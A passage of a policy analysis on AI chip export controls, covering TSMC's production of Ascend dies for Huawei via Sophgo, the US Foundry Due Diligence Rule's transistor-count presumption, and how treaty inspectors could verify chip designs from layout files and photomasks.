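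The US government then ordered TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers chips of 7 nanometres or below that could run AI models, starting on 11 November, according to GZERO Media's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*. In January 2025 the government put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei and issued a rule that treats advanced chips as AI accelerators unless there is good evidence that they aren't.

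Later teardowns found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C as well. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of that processor. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* had already claimed that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies.

### The possible penalty

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2025). The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million.

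The government sometimes asks for less than the maximum fine. In 2023 Seagate, a US maker of disk drives, paid $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, a fine of about 27% of their value. Applied Materials, which makes chip-factory equipment, paid the maximum in February 2026. It had sent China's SMIC about $126 million worth of machines without permission and settled for $252 million, twice their value, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). At those two rates, the fines on sales of $500 million would be roughly $136 million and $1 billion.

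TSMC does not appear to have been fined yet, although SemiAnalysis writes as if it had been. The committee's letter of August 2026 still calls the penalty "potential", and there seems to have been no public settlement by early December.

### How many dies

The published estimates range from hundreds of thousands of chips to nearly three million, and none comes from TSMC's or Sophgo's own records.

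The lowest and oldest figure comes from media reports around November 2024, which said Sophgo had ordered hundreds of thousands of chips, according to a later Reuters story by Freifeld. The figure of two million first appeared in March 2025 in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them.

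The estimate of nearly three million comes from Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US institute RAND, in the Reuters story about the fine. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China repeats it as fact. The report's footnote cites a Reuters story from October 2024, six months before Heim's estimate appeared, so the citation is probably a mistake. Patel and colleagues later gave a figure of more than 2.9 million dies, which may or may not be independent of Heim's.

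The $500 million figure comes from SemiAnalysis, and the committee's letter repeats it. The figure is exactly half of the possible $1 billion fine, which the SemiAnalysis article also mentions. Someone may therefore have calculated the figure from the fine, in which case neither number is evidence for the other.

The estimates are easier to compare when converted to wafers. CSIS calculates that a wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910B's size. The 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. The last row of the table assumes $10,000 per wafer, a commonly quoted price for 7-nanometre production.

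| Estimate | Origin | Wafers | 910Cs after packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million dies | Unnamed government officials | 25,000 | 750,000 |
| Nearly 3 million dies | A RAND researcher | 37,000 | 1.1 million |
| $500 million of wafers | A chip research firm | 50,000 | up to 1.5 million |

The first two rows assume that every die on a wafer is usable. If a quarter of the dies were too defective to use, 50,000 wafers would yield three million usable ones, so the $500 million and Heim's figure could well describe the same purchase. The officials' "more than 2 million" is consistent with this.

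Even if the low estimate is right, the dies made a large difference to Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the company's output at 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and think it would have been much lower without the stock of TSMC dies. Halting shipments and blacklisting Sophgo did not recover any of those dies.

### How the dies reached Huawei

Little is publicly known about what happened to the dies after they left TSMC. The committee's letter implies that they left unpackaged. According to heise, TechInsights found that the 910B's packaging closely resembled TSMC's CoWoS and suspected it was a Chinese copy. If so, a packaging company in China probably joined the dies to their memory, but the published accounts don't identify it.

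They also don't establish whether Sophgo sold the dies to Huawei directly or through another company, who paid for the masks, or who gave Sophgo the design file. The committee calls Sophgo a front company without qualification. Heim was more careful and said the dies matched Sophgo's design and "likely" ended up with Huawei. Sophgo had a lot to lose because its sister company Bitmain depended on TSMC for mining chips, so heise thought Sophgo's involvement would be surprising.

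It's hard to see how a die could match the main compute die of a Huawei processor without Huawei's involvement, so it seems unlikely that this was a Sophgo product that was simply resold. But the match doesn't show how many people at Sophgo knew about the arrangement, or whether a manager set it up without the owners' knowledge. Many of Sophgo's engineers might have truthfully told an inspector that they knew nothing about it.

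### What TSMC could have noticed

TSMC could have refused the order without knowing about Huawei. Heim said the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. Sophgo openly sold AI chips, so its lie may have been mainly about who owned the chip and perhaps how it performed. The case is therefore limited evidence about disguise under a production cap. TSMC made tens of thousands of wafers for a hidden customer, but there is no sign that anyone passed the die off as a phone processor. A foundry under a cap would have had to count it as an accelerator regardless of who ordered it.

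The quantity was also a warning sign. Three million dies over two years is about 1.5 million a year, while Nvidia reportedly shipped about a million of its H20 chips to China in 2024, according to CSIS. If the dies had been for its own products, Sophgo would have been one of the largest suppliers of AI chips in China, yet it had no visible product line to match. This may have been less obvious at the time, since orders arrive in stages and TSMC could have expected Sophgo to grow.

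The order was small for TSMC. *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Pan, 2025) reports that the company's sales to mainland China were on track for $10.4 billion in 2024, up 26% from the year before. At $500 million, Sophgo's wafers would be less than 3% of those sales over 2023 and 2024. They would not have stood out in overall sales, but a comparison of each customer's orders with its known products might have raised questions.

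The delivery of bare dies was another clue, because a design house that receives dies with memory interfaces needs another company to attach the memory. TSMC could have asked for the packaging company's name and for proof that it was making finished Sophgo products.

### Comparing new designs with old ones

TSMC had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910, and the chip that Sophgo ordered closely resembled it, according to Shilov's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Shilov's later Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, states that the dies were the original design. If so, TSMC could have recognised them by comparing the new design file with its archive.

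The second claim is doubtful. It was made alongside an assertion that the 910B and 910C contain nothing made by TSMC, which conflicts with the teardowns. The 910B's compute die is also nearly 50% larger than the original, so Huawei had changed a good deal. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC made the original on its N7+ process, which prints some layers with extreme ultraviolet light, while TechInsights identified the later die as N7HPC. Moving a design from one process to the other generally requires a new layout.

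How well an archive works therefore depends on what the software compares:

- **Whole files.** A computer can reduce each design file to a short fingerprint and look for an identical one. This takes almost no effort, but moving a single wire changes the fingerprint. It would have found nothing in Sophgo's file.
- **Blocks of layout.** An AI die repeats the same computing core many times. Software can search for that core's shapes in older files, even if the new die has more cores or a different outline. This works best when both designs use the same process and the same library of basic circuits.
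- **Circuits.** Software can also work out from the layout which transistors connect to which, and compare the connections. Much of this pattern survives when engineers redraw a core for another process, though they usually make improvements at the same time. The comparison takes a lot of computing and would produce partial matches that an engineer has to judge.

If Huawei reused its core, comparing circuits would have had a reasonable chance of finding it. The public record doesn't show whether TSMC tried such a comparison.

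False alarms are manageable but take some work. Unrelated chips often share blocks because their designers licensed them from the same supplier, so the software would have to ignore everything in the foundry's catalogue. The remaining blocks are mostly the design house's own work. If two supposedly unrelated companies used the same AI core, they would need to explain why, although one might be able to show a licence from the other.

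A foundry that never worked for Huawei would have no Huawei designs in its archive to compare against, unless a treaty body collected fingerprints from all foundries. Customers would probably object to their unreleased designs being used to check other companies' designs, even if only the fingerprints left the building. A hidden customer could also evade the check by designing a new core, but that takes skilled engineers and a year or more, and existing software might not run on it. A complicit factory would evade it by handing over a different file.

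### PowerAIR, Phytium and Enflame

After the Huawei finding, TSMC reviewed its other customers and dropped PowerAIR, a company registered in Singapore. Pan found that the company had existed since September 2023 and had an office address in a downtown skyscraper, but no website and no public phone number or email address. It listed its business as engineering design and consultancy. Three people familiar with the matter linked TSMC's decision to a possible breach of US export controls. What PowerAIR ordered, and whether it received any chips, is not public.

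PowerAIR was an easy customer to vet, since half an hour with public records would have raised doubts. TSMC still accepted it as a customer and stopped supplying it only after the Huawei discovery.

TSMC made chips for Phytium, a Chinese processor company, through the Taiwanese design-service firm Alchip until the US government blacklisted Phytium in April 2021 for its part in supercomputers used by China's military. Phytium was a real design house with its own products, and its relationship with Alchip was not a disguise. The problem was the final user, China's military, which was one step further removed from TSMC than Phytium.

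Phytium itself appears as a front in a later case. Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for exporting its tools to a Chinese military university. The House Select Committee on China lists Phytium among the entities through which the tools passed. So an established design house with real products can also serve as a front, at least for software.

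A design-service firm played a more active part in the reported trade that supplied Huawei with Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, packaged with cheap logic dies. According to SemiAnalysis' account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, CoAsia shipped the memory to the design-service firm, Faraday, which worked with a packaging house to assemble the packages. Patel and colleagues believe the trade stopped after they exposed it, and they base this partly on the companies' revenue returning to normal. An outside analyst can see an unexplained jump in a supplier's sales without entering a factory.

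Enflame, a Chinese AI chip company, poses a different problem because it ordered chips under its own name. The committee's report mentions a continuing dispute over how to classify Enflame's S60 processor and cites a February 2026 NBC News story about possible export violations. Checks on Enflame's owners, staff and past products would show that it is a genuine AI chip company, but not whether the S60 exceeds the legal limits. That depends on the chip and on whose performance figures the foundry uses.

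### How customer checks perform

TSMC has widened its checks since these cases. Under guidance from November 2026, it examines where customers operate, their parent companies and main shareholders, their packaging providers and their shipping routes. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter, who said the checks also cover orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that foundries can also no longer simply accept the performance figures a customer supplies.

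The table applies four common checks to the cases above and to a front company that a state has built with care.

| Check | PowerAIR | Sophgo | Enflame | Front built by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Little public information | No public link to Huawei | A known AI chip company | Clean on paper |
| Staff and offices | A registered address | More than ten research sites | Real | Real |
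| Past products | None known | AI chips and processors | AI chips | A few real ones |
| Plausible demand | Order size not public | Doubtful at millions of dies | No known problem | Hard to fake for long |

Checks on ownership, staff and products expose a carelessly set up front company, but they would not have exposed Sophgo. The demand check is the only one in the table that probably would have, and only if someone had added up Sophgo's orders.

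Payments and delivery addresses are also worth checking. The committee's report describes an alleged smuggling scheme in which companies in Hong Kong and China, not the stated buyers, paid for restricted AI chips. In another case, the exporter was a Florida real estate company. But suspects in a server-smuggling case allegedly showed auditors dummy machines and fabricated documents, so someone who can recognise the product also needs to visit the buyer to verify the paperwork.

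A government could set up a front company that passes most of these checks. It might hire 100 engineers to design a modest camera chip, then sell the chip, over three years in all. At $100,000 per engineer a year, their pay would total $30 million, or 6% of what Sophgo's wafers reportedly cost. If the company then ordered AI accelerator dies under the name "second-generation camera chip", the foundry would see a reliable customer with a product on the market. Taking over a struggling chip design company would be faster than building one.

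Lists of approved customers can be abused in a similar way. CSIS warns that a company on the US government's list of trusted chip designers might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies in September 2025, nearly a year after the Sophgo finding, though they offer no public proof for individual orders. These products are not AI accelerators, but they worry that getting them from TSMC leaves SMIC more capacity to make accelerators. This would matter less under a production cap, since SMIC would still have to declare or hide the accelerators it made.

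Demand is the hardest thing for a state's front company to fake, because real products have to exist in roughly the right numbers. If the company orders a million camera chips, inspectors can ask who bought the cameras, buy some in shops and check that they contain the declared die. A front that sells only 50,000 cameras would have to account for the other 950,000 dies. It could claim that the dies are in storage, where inspectors can count them, or that the police bought the cameras, a claim that a government could refuse to let inspectors verify. The parties could agree in advance that any die above the accelerator threshold counts against the buyer's country unless inspectors can find it in a permitted product.

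But this takes time. A camera maker might reasonably need a year to use up a large order, and Huawei probably had the Sophgo dies within that time. Discovery also depended on outsiders getting hold of a 910B, and TechInsights could not have taken one apart if Huawei had kept them all in closed data centres.

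## The US rule that presumes an advanced chip is an AI accelerator

Before 2025, a foundry could usually accept a customer's word that a chip was below the US performance thresholds, unless something about the order looked wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security reversed this in January 2025, three months after TSMC learned where Sophgo's dies had gone. Its Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires a foundry or packaging house to treat every advanced logic chip as a controlled AI chip until it has a specified kind of evidence that the chip is something else. A treaty could likewise require a factory to prove that the chips it declares as phone processors are phone processors.

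The presumption covers any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. Phone, laptop and console processors have used such processes since about 2015, so nearly all current ones are initially presumed to be accelerators.

The foundry has to presume both that the chip meets paragraph a of the 3A090 entry and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Without the second presumption, a customer could get any chip with a TPP below 4,800 exempted by writing "camera chip" on the order.

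### Three ways to overcome the presumption

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they state |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | An approved or authorised design house | TPP and performance density show that the chip is not in 3A090.a |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China and certain other countries | The packaged chip is below a transistor limit |
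| Approved packaging house | A packaging house on a US government list | The packaged chip is below the same limit |

The list of approved designers started with 33 companies, including Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Nvidia and AMD. US officials looked at each company's record on export controls, its history of buying advanced chips and its ability to prevent diversion. A new applicant must agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A company can't apply if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

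Authorised designer status temporarily spares most other companies from waiting for approval. A design house qualifies if its headquarters are in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, it has no parent in China or the other excluded places, and it gives the foundry certain information to pass on to the bureau (BIS). These requirements were due to tighten on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a design house must have applied for approval, and its authorised status ends 180 days after it applies.

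Designers that the US government has not vetted can use the two packaging routes. The foundry or one of the 24 packaging houses on the original list has to state that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later.

Law firms have summarised these limits differently. The rule's text treats the 30-billion-transistor limit and the higher limits for chips without HBM as alternatives, and ArentFox Schiff does the same. Wilson Sonsini describes two facts and says the foundry must attest to both. Under the rule's text, one is enough, so a package with 28 billion transistors passes even if it contains HBM.

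The rule's text appears to contain two drafting errors. It gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit for chips without HBM would drop from 35 billion transistors back to 30 billion for that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumably meant the 35-billion limit to continue. In another sentence, the bureau tells foundries to be suspicious of packages "below" 30 billion transistors, but its explanation of that sentence uses "exceeding", which makes more sense. In February 2025, the bureau corrected a different line and reprinted this one unchanged.

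### How to count the transistors

The rule uses an "aggregated approximated transistor count". The foundry multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. On a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 250 mm² die counts as 25 billion, and a package with two of them counts as 50 billion. Memory doesn't count, and neither do I/O dies from older processes.

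The result is an upper bound, because no real chip is packed that tightly everywhere. If it is below the limit, the foundry needs no further calculation. If it is slightly above, the foundry can use standard design software to estimate the actual number of transistors from the design file. A 320 mm² die on the same process would count as 32 billion transistors by the first method but might actually have 27 billion.

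Adding up the transistors on all the dies in a package prevents a designer from avoiding the limit by splitting a processor into chiplets. But the count covers only one package, so four separately packaged chips with 28 billion transistors each could sit on one circuit board, and each would be under the limit.

### Why the limit is no longer 50 billion

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose process and transistor count over performance because foundries and packaging houses can determine the first two without relying on the customer's word. According to the bureau, the old warning sign of 50 billion transistors did not help foundries with orders for smaller chips. The table uses the H100 to estimate how far below 50 billion transistors a chip could be and still exceed the performance thresholds. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 TPP per billion transistors.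 The table assumes the same ratio and transistor density for smaller chips.

| Transistors | Role in the rules | TPP | Die area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | Warning sign from 2023, with HBM | 9,895 | 509 |
| 40 billion | Limit without HBM from 2029 | 7,916 | 407 |
| 35 billion | Limit without HBM in 2027 | 6,927 | 356 |
| 30 billion | General limit | 5,937 | 305 |

At this ratio, a chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with only about 24 billion transistors, so the old warning sign was set about twice as high as it should have been, and the new limit is still somewhat too high.

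### A phone chip, two gaming GPUs and an AI chip

When Qualcomm or MediaTek orders a phone processor, it gives the foundry a data sheet with the chip's TPP and performance density. Both figures are well below the thresholds, which overcomes the presumption that the chip is an AI accelerator.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, can't use this route. In May 2025 it launched the XRING O1, a phone processor with 19 billion transistors on a 109 mm² die made by TSMC. Even if the process fitted 250 million transistors per square millimetre, the die would count as having only 27 billion transistors. Under the original rule, TSMC could therefore ship the chip after packaging it outside China, or after an approved packaging house had vouched for it. The bureau has since narrowed the options for designers like Xiaomi.

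The die in Nvidia's RTX 5070, a gaming GPU, has about 31 billion transistors, but the transistor limit doesn't matter because Nvidia is an approved designer. The card's TPP of 1,976 and performance density of about 7.5 would put it in paragraph a.2 if it were for data centres. The foundry therefore relies on Nvidia's word about which market the card is for, as well as about its performance.

A Chinese start-up with an identical die would fail the transistor count in 2026, because the die's 31 billion transistors exceed the general limit. The same die would pass in 2027 if the package contained no HBM and a company entitled to do so vouched for it.

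The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, above the 4,800 threshold, so it is on the control list regardless of its market or what its data sheet says. The foundry can still send the dies to a packaging house in most countries under a licence exception for manufacturing, but only if the chip's designer is approved or authorised.

Suppose an unapproved designer orders an accelerator with 28 billion transistors and no HBM. At the H100's performance per transistor, it would have a TPP of 5,541 and a performance density of 19.4, making it a controlled chip by a clear margin. But its transistor count is below the 30 billion threshold, so the foundry overcomes the presumption if it packages the chip outside the excluded countries and states the count correctly. The designer has still broken the law by hiding the chip's performance, but the transistor test gives the foundry no reason to refuse the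 order.

Such a chip is realistic. Groq's first processor has about 27 billion transistors, no HBM and a TPP of 6,000. Apple's M4, a 2024 processor for tablets and laptops, also has no HBM. It has 28 billion transistors, but its neural processing unit has a TPP of only about 300, so the two chips can't be told apart by transistor count.

A buyer would need about 28,600 of the hypothetical chips to match the arithmetic throughput of 10,000 H100s. Like the 247 mm² chips described earlier, they would use no more silicon in total than the H100s but would be harder to link together.

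### The customer form and the reports

A foundry that works for an authorised designer has to fill in a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer and its order. Some concern the company, such as whether it lacks a website, whether its phone number belongs to a different country from its address, and whether public records contradict its account of its business. Others concern the order, such as whether the quantity is too large for a company of that size, whether the customer is paying more than the market price, and whether the money comes from a country with no other part in the deal. Every "yes" is a warning sign that the foundry has to investigate before it proceeds.

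The answer to the first question would have been "yes" for PowerAIR, which had no website. A front company carefully built by a government would probably have trouble only with the question about quantity.

The foundry sends the form to the bureau with its quarterly report on the designer's chips, so officials can notice a small company with very large orders. However, the reporting requirement covers only authorised designers. The US government is more concerned about Chinese designers that rely on a packaging route, but their orders don't have to appear in these reports.

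### Too loose or too strict

In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China called the transistor exceptions "a fundamental flaw". It argued that a Chinese designer could stay just below the transistor limit, leave out HBM and still have a foundry in an allied country make chips that exceed the US thresholds. The committee wants Congress to have the bureau remove the exceptions and vet designers faster.

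The 28-billion-transistor example supports the committee's technical claim. The bureau had been less concerned in the rule itself, writing that a chip below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. This may be true of the chips that honest customers order, since most small chips are for phones and similar products, but we can infer little from it about a customer who designs a chip around the limit.

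Without the exceptions, foundries would need a licence for every advanced chip from an unapproved designer, including ordinary phone and car chips. The bureau expected its rule to produce only 375 additional licence applications a year, probably in large part because of the exceptions. Faster vetting would not help Chinese designers, because they can't become approved.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked for changes in the other direction:

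- **Small chips.** The association wants to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors because they are unlikely to be used for AI training. If necessary, it would accept a version limited to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a connection to other dies. At the H100's ratio, a 10-billion-transistor chip has a TPP of 1,979, which is enough for paragraph a.2 if it is for data centres.
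- **Shared wafers.** Design houses often test new designs on a wafer that they share with other customers, and each design typically yields a few hundred dies. The association wants to exempt these wafers, or at least up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. If the dies were like the 28-billion-transistor chip, 600 of them would have the arithmetic performance of 210 H100s, far more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.
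- **Dummy transistors.** Designers add transistors that do nothing, because an even pattern makes the wafer easier to manufacture. The association doesn't want these to count. But someone would have to examine the layout to confirm that they really do nothing, and the simple calculation from die area would no longer be enough.
- **Early statements.** The foundry needs the packaging house's statement before it ships the wafers, when no finished package exists. The packaging house can therefore describe only what it plans to build.

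The last complaint is the most useful for treaty design, although the association raises it to get rid of the requirement. A company's statement about how it plans to package a die is only a promise, so an inspector would need to return after packaging to check whether the company had kept it.

### The doubt about the licence requirement

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule determines which chips a foundry must treat as controlled. The duty to get a licence for them comes from a different part of the regulations, and this split has caused more than a year of legal uncertainty.

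In its correction of February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that chips presumed to be AI accelerators needed a licence for every destination. This worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader system of licences for AI chips that the Biden administration had published one day before the foundry rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. If that also ended the worldwide requirement, a foundry could presume that a chip was an AI accelerator and still ship it without a licence to a front company in Singapore, for example.

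The bureau extended the designers' deadline in April 2026, which suggests that it thought the foundry rule was still in force, but it did not say whether it was. On 31 May the bureau issued guidance that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need a licence. A week later, two senators asked for tighter rules on foundries that make AI chips for such subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). But guidance about known subsidiaries only helps a foundry to a limited extent if its customer is hiding its parent company.

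Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a 17 July letter to the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, that the administration had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it work. Kessler had told Congress that a foundry supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, but Warren said he had not confirmed that the bureau was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

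John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the same problem on 6 August but called it an ambiguity. To the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout. Moolenaar suggested that the bureau either confirm in writing that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate requirement for them.

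Warren and Moolenaar may both be right, because Warren's letter concerns what a foundry could legally have done and Moolenaar's mostly concerns what foundries did. TSMC was facing a possible fine of $1 billion or more and had little reason to test a generous reading of the law. A foundry with less to lose might have acted differently. Neither letter names a shipment that went through the gap.

In a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, but kept the presumption. Advanced AI chips now need a licence for several groups of countries and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US companies in those five. Neither the bureau's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes mentions a separate worldwide requirement for foundries like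 the one Moolenaar proposed. The presumption is still in force in December 2026 and clearly matters for shipments to the listed countries, but its effect elsewhere is less certain.

The bureau also reduced the number of ways foundries and packaging houses can overcome the presumption for unapproved designers. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The South Korean article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the US government has sharply cut back the approved-packaging-house route to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries. It predicts that this will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging houses. The change does part of what the House committee wanted, but it also harms companies that had probably done nothing wrong. The public can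 comment on it until 19 January 2027.

### Using a presumption in a treaty

Under ordinary inspections, an inspector who suspects that some wafers carry accelerators has to find evidence. If the factory loses a file or delays a visit, the inspector has nothing to report. With a presumption, every advanced die would count against the cap until inspectors confirmed that it was a permitted product, so any delay would hurt the factory's country. The presumption would be especially useful against a complicit factory, whose government can always find a reason to refuse access.

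The US rule's ways of overcoming the presumption would not work in a treaty, because they all rely on a statement from a company that the US government trusts or can punish for lying. A complicit state-owned foundry has no reason to fear its own government, so a treaty could not rely on its statements about its own packages. Lists of approved designers have a similar problem if each government draws up its own. Most companies on the US list are American and none is Chinese, so China would be unlikely to accept it. Inspectors or laboratories that answer to the other parties would have to provide the evidence instead. The US requirement that approved designers admit US officials for on-site reviews is closer to what a treaty would need.

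The rule's simple way of counting transistors would also work well for factory inspections. An inspector can measure a die and multiply its area by the highest density the factory's equipment can achieve, without seeing the design file or trusting the managers. Overestimating the density raises the transistor count, which makes the result more cautious.

But the limit would have to be much lower than 30 billion. At the H100's ratio of transistors to TPP, 8 billion transistors are enough for a TPP of 1,600, the lowest level at which US controls apply. Xiaomi's phone processor has more than twice that number. A limit of 8 billion would therefore clear simple chips, such as those for wireless connections, and leave nearly all recent phone and laptop processors for closer examination. Even chips under the limit would need some attention if a factory made them in very large numbers, because a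 designer could get a lot of computing power from many small dies.

The amount of checking is the main practical obstacle. The US rule is workable because most orders come from vetted or authorised designers, for whom a data sheet is enough. A treaty that trusted no designer in advance would have to check every advanced product, though not every wafer. Inspectors could clear each design once and then confirm that later wafers carry the same design.

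## Checking design files and photomasks before production

Inspectors need only files and software to approve a design before production. To confirm that the wafers carry the approved design, they also need access to the photomasks and the machines that use them.

### Source code, netlist, layout and masks

Engineers write the first complete description of a chip as source code, which resembles a computer program and specifies how the contents of each register change at every clock tick. This version is the easiest to read because a multiplier appears as a multiplication sign, and a loop may create 512 copies of it. But the designer chooses the names and comments, and the foundry may never receive the source. According to *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, from the European computing network HiPEAC, even an outside firm that produces the layout may get only the netlist.

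The netlist is a list of logic gates and the wires between them. A gate is a small circuit that computes a function such as AND or OR from a few bits. Software generates the netlist from the source code. One multiplication sign in the source can become thousands of gates, often with no labels to show which belong together.

The layout is the design file that the foundry receives at tape-out. A transistor exists wherever a control electrode crosses a strip of active silicon, so software can count the transistors exactly. It can also trace the wires to reconstruct the netlist, as foundries' standard checks already do.

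The mask set carries the design files' geometry on dozens of glass plates, each about 15 cm square, at four times its size on the wafer. An inspector can see with the naked eye how many times a die repeats on a plate. An H100-sized die fits once, and a 100 mm² phone processor fits about eight times. Seeing finer detail requires a machine that images the plates.

| | Source | Netlist | Layout | Mask set |
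|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | Rough estimate | Close estimate | Exact | Nearly exact, after imaging |
| Memory blocks | Size | Size and connections | Size and position | Regular areas |
| Repeated arithmetic | Directly readable | Needs recognition software | Copies visible, function needs software | Copies visible |
| Memory and link interfaces | Named | Connections | Position and number of contacts | Position |

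Chip companies use automatic proofs to confirm that later versions of a design match the source. *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, the report of a 2013 workshop held by the US research organisations CCC and SRC, describes this practice but warns that testing mainly shows whether a chip does what its designers intended, not whether it does anything else.

The source can also describe circuits that never reach the chip. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a small test chip whose source included a multiply-accumulate block that the designers had deliberately disabled, and which the synthesis software then removed. The designers traced the remaining 288 registers of that kind from the source to the layout and found every one, with no mix-ups. A cheat would instead leave the matrix units out of the source but keep them in the layout,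 so inspectors should base their count on the layout.

### Two designs at tape-out

Suppose a foundry receives two layout files, both labelled as gaming GPUs. One contains AD102, the die in the RTX 4090, and the other contains GH100, the die in the H100.

The inspector's software first measures each die's outline and counts its transistors. Both dies are large and have nearly 80 billion transistors each, so neither is a phone processor. But the transistor count doesn't distinguish them from each other.

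Memory is easy to find because each bit usually takes six transistors in a tiny cell that repeats millions of times. AD102's 96 MB of shared cache has about 805 million such cells, or 4.8 billion transistors. GH100, an accelerator die, has less shared cache, so a lot of memory on a die doesn't by itself indicate an accelerator.

The software then looks for repeated logic. A layout file normally stores a block once and lists the positions where it recurs. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) describes a typical accelerator as arrays of processing elements, each with multiply-accumulate circuits and a few registers, next to on-chip buffers. Both files contain arrays like this, and both have 576 matrix units, but each GH100 unit can do four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per cycle as an AD102 unit.

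The two dies differ most clearly in their interfaces. GH100 has six HBM interfaces with 1,024 data connections each, while AD102's graphics memory interface has 384 in total.

| Complete die | AD102 | GH100 |
|---|---|---|
| Area (mm²) | 608.5 | 814 |
| Transistors (billions) | 76 | 80 |
| Shared cache (MB) | 96 | 60 |
| Matrix units | 576 | 576 |
| 16-bit multiply-accumulates per unit and cycle | 128 | 512 |
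| Memory data connections | 384 | 6,144 |
| Fast chip-to-chip links | None | 18 |
| Ray-tracing units | 144 | None |
| Estimated TPP | 5,945 | 17,270 |

These figures come from Nvidia's specifications, and the last row is based on clock speeds of 2.52 GHz for the RTX 4090 and 1.83 GHz for the H100. An inspector would have to work out the same figures from the file, which contains no clock speed. Timing software can estimate the highest possible speed from the gates and wires, but the maker may choose to run the chip more slowly.

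That choice matters for borderline products such as the gaming die, which falls below a TPP of 4,800 at about 2.03 GHz. A designer could promise to sell it at 2 GHz and raise the speed later. The uncertainty about performance hardly matters for an H100, because its GH100 die would have to run at about 0.51 GHz to fall below the same threshold, and nobody would build such an expensive chip to run that slowly.

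The inspector would reject the label on the GH100 file. A more careful cheater could add some ray-tracing units and a display output. These features should not exempt a chip, because they take up little of the die. The matrix units and memory interfaces are harder to leave out because the accelerator needs them.

### Software that recognises circuits

In this example the inspector's software can recognise a multiplier among unlabelled gates. Researchers have worked on this for decades, mostly to find hidden tampering or to understand undocumented old chips. They usually divide the netlist into groups of related gates and compare each group with a library of known circuits. One clue is that all the bits of a number tend to pass through nearly identical logic. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) cites an early tool of this kind that identified 45% to 94%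 of the components in realistic test circuits.

Newer tools use graph neural networks, which treat each gate as a point and each wire as a line between points. Every gate starts with a few numbers that describe its type and surroundings. The network repeatedly combines each gate's numbers with those of its neighbours, then predicts which kind of block the gate belongs to.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, tested such a network on a benchmark of 37 small arithmetic circuits, using 22 for training. It labelled about 97% of the gates correctly. When they rebuilt the test circuits with different types of adders and multipliers, accuracy fell to about 93%, or 94% with more varied training examples.

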